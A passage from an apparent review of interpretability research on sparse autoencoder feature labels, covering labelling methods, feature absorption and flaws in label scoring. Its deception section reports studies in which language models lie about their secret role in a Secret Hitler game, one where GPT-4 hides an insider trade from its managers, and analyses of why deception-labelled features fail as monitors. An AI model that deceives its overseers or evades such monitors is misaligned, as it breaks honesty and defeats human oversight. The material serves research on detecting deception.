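A commenter on the post suggested accounting for this by weighting each activation by its strength. Suppose a feature fires 900 times at strength 1 on unrelated text and 100 times at strength 20 on text about the bridge. Only 10% of its activations fit the label, but they account for 2,000 of the 2,900 units of total strength, or 69%. The 10% figure describes what a reader will find by picking activations at random, while the 69% figure comes closer to describing what the feature contributes to the reconstructed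 activations.

The same commenter noted that removing small activations also harms the model's predictions, though less than removing large ones. The model may therefore use the weak activations for something that the label doesn't mention. *automating interpretability with agents 2*, another LessWrong post, sets a stricter standard by requiring a correct label to cover most of a feature's activations and take the weaker ones into account. If the estimate of under 10% is roughly right, the label "the Golden Gate Bridge" doesn't meet that standard.

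### Steering far above the normal range

Steering provides evidence for the label that the top examples do not. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its highest observed strength, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Holding the transit feature at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have. The researchers had chosen both labels by reading texts that activated the features, but they steered on prompts where the features were inactive.

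This supports the claim that the feature's direction, when strong enough, pushes the model towards talking about the bridge. It reveals little about the weak activations, because a direction that has this effect at ten times the maximum activation could contribute to something more general at a hundredth of the maximum. A weak activation could also come from interference and have nothing to do with the bridge.

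Templeton and colleagues tested the code error feature under conditions closer to normal. It fires on misspelled variable names, division by zero and many other bugs in several programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When they forced it to a large negative value on code with a bug, Claude predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug. Because the feature was already active on this code, the result is better evidence that the model uses it to recognise errors. It still doesn't show that the feature activates only on errors.

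### One neuron, three concepts

The strongest examples also depend on the text that researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much this can matter in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is an early language model from Google whose activations have 768 numbers. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through it and recorded the final-layer activation at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They treated each of the 768 numbers as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most strongly.

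Neuron 221 appeared to have a clear meaning in each of three collections, but a different one each time:

| Collection | Sentences | What the strongest examples have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | They describe an event and open with its date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Someone takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

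Someone who had searched only Quora would probably have labeled the neuron "song titles", and more examples from Quora might well have supported that label.

To find out how common this was, two annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether these were the strongest examples for a neuron, the strongest for a random direction in activation space, or ten random sentences:

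| Sentences shown | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The strongest examples for random directions had something in common as often as those for neurons, even though nobody expects a random direction to represent a concept. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents what they share.

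Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region, so a simple classifier could tell the collections apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours within one collection, which tend to be similar. Some patterns hold more widely. In each collection, between 23% and 30% of the word-neuron pairs examined showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the activation rose. Only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and the question-answering passages.

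Searching one large, mixed collection might not reveal the problem. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of collections, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other, so a combined search would have shown only one of the two patterns. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets separately.

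### Dead on one text, alive on another

BERT's units are neurons, not SAE features. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features from their smallest dictionary with 100 random neurons. Opus's labels predicted activations significantly better for the features, which also scored significantly higher for specificity on the 0-to-3 scale. The problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found should therefore be less severe in SAEs. But the labels are still based only on examples from the text that somebody chose to search.

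The extreme case is a feature that never fires on the searched text, as with many in Paulo and colleagues' sample. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried to activate such features. They took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead and used each feature's direction to work out which words it promoted or suppressed in the model's output. They then made about 1,600 prompts per feature from those words. Most were random strings of the words, and some were sentences written by Google's Gemini.

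In SAEs trained on the main activations that pass from layer to layer, 62% of the dead features activated on at least one prompt. In SAEs trained on the output of the MLP, a part of each layer, only 9.1% did.

The prompts that worked were often very unlike ordinary writing. Of the features that fired, 73% fired on a prompt containing only a start-of-text marker and a single word or part of a word, while sentences written by Gemini activated only 12%. Some of these features may represent real but rare concepts, and others may respond to oddities of very short inputs. The experiment proves that the features can fire but doesn't establish that anything in normal use activates them.

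### Near misses

Labellers are more likely to see a feature's other uses if they search more text, and sampling across activation strengths adds examples that activate the feature weakly. They can also look for text that would prove the label wrong.

Random text is poor for testing whether a label is too broad. If the bridge feature did not activate on a passage about the Eiffel Tower, that would count against the label "famous landmarks", but its failure to activate on a recipe would not. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test labels on near misses like the Eiffel Tower passage. They choose these passages by their similarity to text that activates the feature, much as delphi chooses its counterexamples. They report that existing methods tend to produce labels that are too broad, and that testing on near misses exposes biases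 in those methods. This fits the results of Delisle and Tan, whose labels scored noticeably worse when the non-activating snippets came from text that activated a neighbouring feature.

Ma and colleagues also write the label as separate components instead of one phrase, so that it can cover a feature that responds to more than one thing. A component label could describe the bridge feature as firing strongly on the bridge and weakly on other landmarks. In a second method, they improve the label repeatedly by searching a tree of possible revisions. They report that both changes improved the labels.

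Near misses mainly catch labels that are too broad. If the feature doesn't activate on a near miss, the label "the Golden Gate Bridge" would look perfect even if it were too narrow. Text that doesn't fit the label but still activates the feature can show that it is too narrow. Here, that means the Alcatraz snippets and whatever other text causes the weak activations.

They can also separate a concept from the words that usually accompany it. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) examines features that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Reasoning can take many forms, but it often comes with the same few words, such as "first" and "therefore". In a simplified mathematical setting, the study finds that an SAE's preference for few active features can preserve the signal from such words while suppressing the more varied signal from the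 reasoning itself. The resulting feature's top examples would all contain reasoning, so a labeller would naturally call it a reasoning feature. Testing it on a sentence that contains "therefore" but no reasoning would help show whether that label was right.

Someone still has to think of the right near miss. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) give this job to an AI agent called SAGE, which proposes several labels for a feature, designs experiments to test them, and revises them based on the results. SAGE writes its own test sentences, so it isn't limited to the text sample, but it explores only the alternatives it thinks of.

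### Labels from a feature's effect on the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that even a perfect account of when a feature fires would be incomplete, because a feature also changes what the model writes next. In their opening example, a feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it pushes the model's output toward the idea of war. Either description alone would mislead, but together they suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

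They tried two ways of finding the effect. The first uses a list of promoted tokens, as EleutherAI had in 2024, and gives the labeller the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. The second runs 32 random prompts through the model with the feature held at a high value, and records which tokens' scores change most. Both need far less computing than a search through millions of tokens of text. They mainly compared the resulting labels with labels written from the strongest examples, mostly taken from Neuronpedia.

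Each label faced two tests:

- For the input test, Gemini wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average.
- For the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature and, separately, with two random features. GPT-4o mini then read the label and picked which of the three sets of texts it matched, so that guessing would be right a third of the time.

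The researchers ran these tests on 9,600 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and on 2,560 neurons from the chat version of Llama. Labels based on the strongest examples did better on the input test, and labels based on the output did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining all the evidence worked best for SAE features on both tests. On Gemma 2, it beat the best single method by 6% to 10%.

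As expected, the strongest examples predict a feature's effect less well than its output does. The improvement on the input test shows that knowing what a feature promotes can also help a labeller understand when it fires. The tests are fairly crude, since a label can pass the input test with a tiny difference between the two sets of sentences, and one that is much too broad could pass easily. Even the best labels reached only about 66% on the output test for SAEs trained on the main activations, and 45% to 50% for those trained on MLP outputs.

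The researchers also read both kinds of label for 100 Gemma features, using only labels that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the two labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that together give a fuller description | 23% |
| The output label is a more general version of the other | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

The label based on one feature's strongest examples described political events and milestones, while the label based on the feature's output described days, weeks and months. Both labels passed their tests, and neither is necessarily wrong, but a reader who saw only one would form a different idea of the feature from a reader who saw only the other.

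Output labels can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express, so a feature that tracks position in a text may produce a meaningless list of words. They also describe a feature's effects when someone turns it up, which may differ from its effects at naturally occurring strengths.

### Reading the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret features without a text sample or a labeller. They compare a feature's encoder row with the vectors the model assigns to input tokens to find which tokens should activate the feature. For the output side, they list the tokens the feature promotes, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do.

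A feature counts as semantic here if its top ten tokens form a coherent group, meaning they are close in spelling and in the model's own representation, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". On the output side, an average of 24% of features across the layers of Gemma 2 2B and 26% across those of Gemma 2 9B met this standard. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to over half in the last.

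These percentages depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose after inspecting the results. They set each one at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Llama 3 70B classified the token groups without being shown the method's classifications, and the two agreed closely (a kappa of 0.83 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Moving the cutoffs changed the percentages but left the pattern across layers much the same.

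They then removed features while the model was running, to check whether the effects predicted from the weights were real. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable non-semantic feature did. They tested only the text that activated each feature most strongly, so the result may not hold for weak activations.

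The method mainly adds a kind of feature that text-based labels would probably miss. A language model uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some features influence which earlier tokens the next layer draws from. Removing one group of these features changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing comparable features did. The strongest examples of such a feature might share a subject only by coincidence, or have nothing in common, but a labeller would still have to give the feature a label.

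A meaningful feature can fail the semantic test. The test favors groups of similar words, and a concept that appears in many different words may not form such a group. The Golden Gate Bridge feature might fail, since "Gate", "San" and "fog" have little in common as words. The method also produces lists of tokens and numbers instead of a description, so a person or a language model still has to interpret them.

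### Asking a model to put the direction into words

In *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a feature's label from the feature's direction alone. The researchers add the direction to the model's own activations while it reads a fixed request to explain the feature. They train the later layers to answer with a label, using up to 48,000 already labeled features. After training, the model can label new features without seeing any text that activates them.

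Their largest model, based on Gemma 3 27B, did best. They compared its labels with Neuronpedia's for features that it had not seen in training, and another model judged whether the two agreed. The features were all ones whose Neuronpedia labels had passed a quality filter, which was stricter for the second and third sets below:

| Test set | Number of features | Agreement before training | Agreement after training |
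|---|---|---|---|
| Standard filter | 1,000 | 1.6% | 52.3% |
| Strict filter, features with low index numbers | 200 | 2.5% | 80.5% |
| Strict filter, features from the whole dictionary | 1,000 | 1.2% | 56.1% |

The direction clearly carries a lot of information about what the feature means, and the model can learn to express it. The same model also labelled features from another SAE on the same layer, with agreement between 56.5% and 65.9%. Smaller models did much worse, with the best version based on Gemma 3 1B reaching 19.6% on the first kind of test set.

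Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a label can agree with Neuronpedia's without being accurate. Neuronpedia's labels come from the strongest examples, so a model trained to imitate them may miss whatever those examples leave out. If the model's label captured something that Neuronpedia's had missed, the test could count that as a mistake. In one published case, Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new model's is "forever". The feature's strongest activations were all on the word "forever", so the shorter label is arguably better. For a feature that Neuronpedia labels as energetic social activities and atmospheres, the model wrote "lively atmosphere", and the active word was always "lively".

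Meng and colleagues also added two directions at once to see whether the model was responding to their content. When they combined a feature for love and enthusiasm with one for coffee, the model wrote "love of coffee". Such examples suggest that the model isn't just recalling a label for each direction, but they are hand-picked. Nobody has tested whether the model's labels describe weak activations better than the usual labels do.

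Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, offer another way to get a description from inside the model, by turning a whole activation into a paragraph of text. In a small informal experiment on Gemma 3 27B, a labeller received these paragraphs for a feature's five strongest examples instead of the examples. For 40 random features, the resulting labels scored about the same as ordinary labels, and both were close to chance when tested on the sixth to fifteenth strongest examples.

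We can see why in one of those features, whose top three examples were about selling things on Redbubble, a website for custom-printed goods. Its ordinary label described that pattern. But the fourth example appeared to come from a site that sold honey, the seventh was a note about a software fix, and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit. The pattern had disappeared before the end of the top ten, well above the weak activations that cause problems for the Golden Gate Bridge label.

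## Deception features that stay silent when a model lies

A feature can cause false alarms by activating weakly on unrelated text, and it can also fail to activate on text that fits its label. The second failure matters for features labelled as deception, because researchers hope to use them to catch models that lie. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, put language models in a game where lying was the easiest way to win, and reported that features with deception labels rarely activated during the lies.

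### A game in which lying wins

The game is adapted from the party game Secret Hitler. Three of the five players are Liberals, one is a Fascist and one is the Fascist Leader. The Fascists win if the players elect the Fascist Leader president within ten rounds; otherwise, the Liberals win.

The language model plays the Fascist Leader in a game whose first five rounds the researchers wrote in advance. They also wrote the start of the sixth, in which three players nominate the model for president and two ask it directly which side it is on. The model then has to give a speech. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and a new president can pardon a lie. A model that admits to being a Fascist will probably lose.

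All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers ran each model only 2 to 30 times, so the rates for individual models are rough. Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10 games, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lied in all of theirs. Renaming the sides Snails and Slugs, to remove the politics, made no obvious difference.

The prompt tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win", and DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out any claim about spontaneous lying. This is less of a problem for a test of features, because the prompt also states the model's true role, and a model that falsely calls itself a Liberal is contradicting that information.

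### Which features fired

Most of the 38 models, including Claude and GPT, have no public SAE, so the evidence about features in the game comes from two open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3 70B.

For Gemma, the researchers used a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features and searched Neuronpedia's labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". Four of the features they found were labelled as deception and betrayal, falsehoods in political speech, deception and manipulation, and misinformation in the news. All four stayed inactive in most of the lies, and only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

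The paper gives no firing rates, so "most" could mean 60% of the lies or 99%. One appendix also lists two of the silent features as "consistently flagged", but it is unclear whether this means that the keyword search found them or that they fired during the lies.

The bigger gap is that the researchers didn't compare the lies with honest answers. They could have run the same game with the model as a Liberal, so that "I am a Liberal" was true. A feature that fired on 20% of the lies and none of the true statements would be useful evidence of lying. But the secrecy feature may fire whenever a game involves hidden roles, whether or not the model lies about its role.

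### Steering more than 100 features

DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying. They used a dashboard from Goodfire, an interpretability company, on which −1 suppresses a feature completely and +1 raises it to its maximum. They hand-picked more than 100 features whose labels related to deception, lying, scheming, identity and similar subjects.

Turning down a single deception feature never produced an honest answer. The model lied whether the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. However, the researchers could use the same dashboard to stop the model from mentioning bananas by adjusting a banana feature.

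There were a few exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but the text became much less coherent.
- Raising a feature for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.
- Raising a feature for people falling for deception or trickery made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise did not.

The last exception suggests that at least one feature with a relevant label can affect lying. But with more than 100 features and few trials, a few odd results are to be expected.

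The failure to prevent lying is also weaker evidence than it looks. If steering at −1 sets a feature to zero, it has no effect on a feature that is already at zero. Llama's deception features may have been as silent as Gemma's, in which case steering them could not have changed anything. We can't tell, because the researchers measured feature activity in Gemma and steered Llama. Suppressing features one at a time would also do little if the tendency to lie were spread over many of them, as the refusal direction was in the SAE that Kissane and colleagues trained on web text.

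### Insider trading

A second test seemed to go better. DeLeeuw and colleagues wrote 149 prompts by recombining wordings from a study by Scheurer and colleagues. In that study, GPT-4 acted as a stock trader, traded on an inside tip and hid this from its managers. DeLeeuw's team gave the prompts to a compressed version of Llama 70B and separated the replies that made the trade from those that found the trade but did not make it. They counted all other replies as refusals, and these were the majority.

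This time they did not search for labels. They averaged each feature's activation over the trades and over the refusals, and ranked the features by the difference:

`difference = |mean activation for trades - mean activation for refusals|`

They also plotted the activations with t-SNE, which maps similar points close together in two dimensions. Trades and refusals formed separate clusters with the SAEs for both an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the 70-billion-parameter model. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that unlabelled activity can separate deceptive answers from compliant ones, even though the labelled features had failed.

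The top-ranked features may simply distinguish replies that place an order from replies that don't. In the smaller SAE, which did have labels, they were for quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. Also, making the trade isn't a lie, and in the original study the model lied only later, when it reported to its managers.

The clusters could also reflect how the prompts were worded. If some wordings led to trades more often than others, a map that separated the wordings would separate the replies too. The researchers did not test whether the pattern held for new wordings.

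The two tests therefore differ in both the task and how the features were chosen. DeLeeuw and colleagues partly addressed this by checking the keyword features on some of Scheurer and colleagues' examples, where the model does lie, and most of the features did not activate there either. They did not try choosing features by comparing lies with honest answers in the game.

### Four explanations for the silence

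At least four things could keep a deception feature silent during a lie, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The dictionary has no feature for lying | A probe detects the lies, but no feature or small group of features does |
| The feature responds to text about deception | It fires on an honest article about fraud, but not on a lie |
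| The label is too broad | It fires on new text like its top examples, but not on other text that fits the label |
| The feature has holes | It often fails to fire on new text like its top examples |

The first explanation is plausible because the Gemma dictionary is small. A concept would have to occur about once in 16,000 tokens to be likely to get its own feature, going by the threshold that Templeton and colleagues found. Web text often mentions lies, but it may seldom contain a lie that the model can recognise as one. If so, training the SAE on chat text might help, as it did for refusal. But SAEs do seem to keep at least some information about deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tested Gemma 2 27B and found that classifiers using all of an SAE's features detected deception about as well as classifiers using the activations, or slightly worse.

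Labellers work from short snippets, where a lie usually looks like any other statement unless the surrounding text exposes it. The snippets that lead to the label "deception" will therefore mostly be ones that talk about deception, which a lie such as "I am a Liberal" does not do. A feature that did fire on lies might be labelled by their subject matter instead, and a keyword search for "deception" would miss it.

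The game's rules mention deception and lying, so a feature for text about deception should fire on the prompt, even if it does not fire on the speech. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report activations on the prompt and the speech separately.

The third explanation is a more ordinary labelling error, such as labelling a feature "deception" when it fires only on accusations of lying in politics. The fourth is a defect in the feature itself, a problem that other researchers have studied in detail.

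### How one feature absorbs part of another

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one reason features fail to activate when they should. They studied features for the first letter of a word, because spelling determines which words should activate them. For each letter, they trained a probe on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and compared it with the most similar feature in each of many Gemma Scope SAEs. None of the SAEs identified first letters as well as the probes did.

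In one SAE with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 looked like a good detector of words starting with S. Its F1 score, which is high only if a feature fires on most S words and on little else, was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a probe classified it correctly. Feature 1085 fired on "short" and its variants instead.

Feature 1085 carried the missing information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the main feature did on other S words, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" component. Removing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of the feature's direction, removing the rest had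 no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and the meaning of "short" is (0, 1). The word "sun" then produces the activation (1, 0), ignoring its own meaning, and "short" produces (1, 1). Two dictionaries can rebuild both perfectly:

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder row of the S feature | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
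| Encoder row of the "short" feature | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Direction of the S feature | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of the "short" feature | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Strengths on "sun": S, "short" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Strengths on "short": S, "short" | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Rebuilt activation for "short" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Sparsity penalty for "short" | 2λ | λ |

With absorption, the S feature's encoder subtracts the "short" direction, so the feature falls to zero on that word. The "short" feature then adds both directions. The reconstruction error is zero with or without absorption, but absorption halves the penalty for "short". If training fixes every direction's length at one, the "short" feature has to fire at 1.41 instead of 1, which still incurs a smaller penalty than two features firing at 1 each.

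Chanin and colleagues prove this for any degree of absorption, δ, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If p_short is the share of tokens that are "short" and p_other the share that are other S words, the average penalty from the two features is:

`penalty = λ (p_short × (2 - δ) + p_other)`

It falls steadily as δ rises, so training pushes towards complete absorption. The proof assumes that the specific concept never occurs without the general one, just as the word "short" always starts with S.

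They confirmed the effect by training small SAEs on four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature stopped firing wherever the specific one fired. Weaker links suppressed the general feature only partially. When the specific concept came with the general one 95% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1 on its own.

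Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs, which limit the number of active features instead of using a sparsity penalty. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active features. Their measure probably undercounts it, since it requires the main feature to be completely inactive and one other feature to dominate. The measure also doesn't work in roughly the last third of Gemma 2 2B's layers.

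Absorption could explain both results from the Secret Agenda game. If a more specific feature had taken over representing lies about one's allegiance, the general deception feature would not fire on them, and suppressing the general feature would have no effect. A dictionary of 16,000 features is unlikely to have one that specific, but a broader feature could also have absorbed these lies, and the secrecy feature that did fire is an obvious candidate. To test this, researchers could train a probe for lying, check whether the secrecy feature's direction includes part of the probe's direction, and remove that part.

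### Features that miss text like their own examples

Absorption is easiest to find when researchers already know which general concept to look for. Tian and colleagues have a language model write new text similar to a feature's examples, a test that can find holes of any kind.

The researchers collected 15 snippets per feature from 2 million tokens of text. Ten were the strongest examples, and the other five were a sample weighted towards strong activations. Each snippet included ten tokens on either side of the active one. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote new texts, with instructions to keep whatever the snippets had in common and vary only what varied among them. A feature's sensitivity score is the share of these new texts that activate it.

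In early trials, the researchers also gave the model an automatically written label for the feature, but this made the new texts less likely to activate it. They thought the labels were sometimes too general, which supports the third explanation for silent deception features.

Most features did well, but the correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was only 0.24, so readable examples are a poor guide to what a feature misses. Eight features had an interpretability score above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero. Three of them may have failed only because the new test texts began with the critical word, which gave the model no context before it.

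Larger dictionaries had less sensitive features. In Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues still found this decline after adjusting for how often features fired. It also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. Features were somewhat more sensitive in SAEs with more active features per token.

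These averages exclude rare features and features that often stopped firing on shortened text. Together, these made up 51% of the sampled features at the smallest size and 79% at the largest. A feature for lying might depend on a long context, and if so, it would probably have been excluded.

Even so, random holes probably don't explain why the deception features stayed silent in the Secret Agenda game. Those features came from a dictionary even smaller than the ones averaging over 0.9. For four such features to miss most of the lies, something would have to make them all fail on the same kind of text. Absorption could do that, but a simpler possibility is that the lies did not resemble the features' top examples.

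### Features that detected impostors

In their paper *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) also used Goodfire features for the same Llama model, but had more success. They built a text version of the video game of the same name, in which five crewmates do tasks and two impostors try to kill them without getting caught. The players discuss who the impostors are and vote to throw someone out. The prompts contain the rules but no examples of how to deceive.

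They did not choose features by searching for labels. They took factual questions with correct and incorrect answers, added instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and looked for the features that differed most between the two conditions. They then tested whether those features could tell impostors from crewmates in the game, using AUROC, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Subject of the feature's label | AUROC |
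|---|---|
| Promoting honesty | 0.967 |
| Deceptive actions | 0.851 |
| Discussions of manipulation (two features) | 0.675 and 0.638 |
| Honesty (several features) | 0.5 |
| Contexts involving deception | 0.182 |

Two features worked well on a task quite different from the one used to choose them. The best one had a label about honesty, so a search for "deception" or "falsehood" would not have found it.

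The last row is the most direct evidence that some deception features respond to talk about deception. Its score of 0.182 means that the feature was usually more active for crewmates than for impostors, so an alarm based on its label would go off mostly for honest players. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the feature may respond to people analysing deception rather than committing it. Crewmates do this kind of analysis in meetings, when they try to work out who is lying.

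However, the target label was the player's role, not whether a statement was false. Each player learns its role from the prompt, and impostors sometimes tell the truth. A feature that responded only to being the impostor would score close to 1 without detecting any lies. The researchers acknowledge that their methods might pick up words associated with each role.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a dataset that could separate lying from playing an impostor. It uses statements from the same game and labels each with the player's role and whether it was false given what the player knew. Crewmates rarely lie, so all 1,616 of their false statements come from replaying a situation and instructing the crewmate to assert a particular falsehood. A feature that detects lying should fire on these statements but not on an impostor's truthful ones.

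Steering failed here too. When Golechha and Garriga-Alonso steered with the best features, small changes didn't affect how the impostors played, and larger ones made the model hallucinate. A feature can be a good sign of deception without controlling it, for example if it reflects the player's role while other features determine the model's output.

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, did change a model's behaviour. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict the output of part of a layer from its input. Their prompts gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden and then asked for it. Suppressing their ten most common deception features together made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Suppressing just two of the ten, one for obscuring information and one for secrets,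 had the same effect, while suppressing pairs drawn from the other eight made the model reveal the word in 46% of those cases on average.

This differs from the Secret Agenda test in ways that may matter. Lim and colleagues steered features that were active on the prompts, and pushed them well below zero by subtracting five times their original strength. They had also chosen the features partly because steering them changed the answer, which makes success more likely. Keeping a secret on instruction is also not the same as lying about it, and suppressing features for secrecy may have weakened the instruction to hide the word. Puzzlingly, when they raised the ten features, half of the replies that had withheld the word now revealed it, which suggests that some of the changes came from disrupting the model.

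## Label scores that can be earned without reading the label

The deception experiments relied heavily on labels. Researchers usually judge a label by a score meant to measure how well it helps predict where the feature fires. But Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the snippets in several public tests contain clues to the right answers. On one large set of tests, a simple rule that ignored the label did better than language models that read it.

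### Clues in the marked tokens

Chen mainly studied fuzzing, in which the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a snippet fit the label. Chen took 500 random features of an SAE for GPT-2 small, for which Neuronpedia stores 1,001 fuzzing tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B scored almost all of these tests. A typical test has 20 snippets on which the feature fires and 5 on which it doesn't.

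The clue comes from the way the software prepares the snippets:

1. It finds a token on which the feature fires most strongly and cuts a 17-token window around it, which puts the peak on the ninth token. This was true of 91.3% of the activating snippets.
2. In an activating snippet, it marks every token with at least 30% of the peak strength. The ninth token is almost always one of them.
3. A silent snippet has no active tokens, so the software marks some at random. But it restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time. All the silent snippets for a feature therefore get marks in the same places, which hardly ever include the ninth token.

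A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token has a mark reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models. The rule doesn't use the labels, so changing them wouldn't affect its score.

The number of marks is also a clue. Silent snippets averaged 3.6 marks and activating snippets 1.9. This is because the software bases the number of marks in a silent snippet on a count of all active tokens, but marks only the stronger ones in an activating snippet. A rule that used only the number of marks scored 0.969.

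Chen also works out the most that any rule of this kind can score. If a rule accepts a share p of the activating snippets and a share q of the silent ones, its balanced accuracy is ½(1 + p − q). For a rule that reads only the marks, the gap between p and q can't exceed the total variation distance, TV. This is the largest difference between the two groups in how often any set of mark patterns occurs. So:

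`balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV)`

Suppose the ninth token is marked in 96% of activating snippets and in no silent ones. The total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' marks is then at least 0.96, and a rule that calls a snippet activating whenever its ninth token is marked scores 0.98. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, TV is 0 and every rule that uses only the marks scores 0.5. Software could make the distributions match by copying the marks from a randomly chosen activating snippet onto each silent one. Chen derived this fix but did not build a test with it.

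### The same problem in other tests

Newer Neuronpedia tests on Gemma 2 2B use 127-token windows in which the peak can be anywhere. On these tests, the rule about the centre token dropped to 0.552, but the rule that counts marks scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. These results cover only 27 tests of 12 features.

The current version of delphi, the widely used labelling software, no longer centres its snippets by default, but it always marks the same position in silent snippets. A rule based on that position scored 0.978 on snippets that Chen built with delphi's code. Chen also found that delphi uses the same seed to draw the labeller's snippets and the scorer's, although the two sets should be separate. As a result, 10 of the 50 test snippets for every feature had also been in the labeller's prompt.

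Simulation, in which the scorer predicts the activation on every token, has a different weakness. The score is usually a correlation over the tokens of all the snippets together, so a scorer gets credit for identifying which snippets activate the feature, even if it can't identify which tokens do. Suppose the invented cancellation feature has strengths 0, 0, 0, 4 and 6 on one five-token snippet and 0 throughout another. A scorer that predicts 1 on every token of the first snippet and 0 on every token of the second gets a correlation of 0.49.

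OpenAI's published test data for GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five strongest snippets first. On 400 of these neurons, a rule that predicted activity throughout the first five snippets and none elsewhere scored 0.227, while GPT-4's published predictions scored 0.160. GPT-4 could not have used this rule because it never saw the order of the list. Chen thought of the rule only after looking at the data. The comparison mostly shows that a score of 0.16 or 0.2 is weak evidence of accurate predictions for individual tokens.

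### Whether the scorers used the clues

Neuronpedia did not store which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the site used a different seed from the reconstruction, the marks in silent snippets would be in other places. When those marks are put in random positions, the centre rule scores 0.880 against the language models' 0.838, but it wins on only 523 of the 1,001 tests, which could easily be chance. The counting rule doesn't depend on the positions, so this uncertainty affects its score of 0.969 less.

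The language models showed no clear sign of using the centre clue. In the tests of 50 further features, each of three scorers judged 16 snippets on which the clue pointed to the wrong answer, and each got 14 or 15 right, though 16 is a small sample. Chen could not tell whether the scorers used the number of marks. The scorers did better on features where the counting rule did better, but some features may be easier for both.

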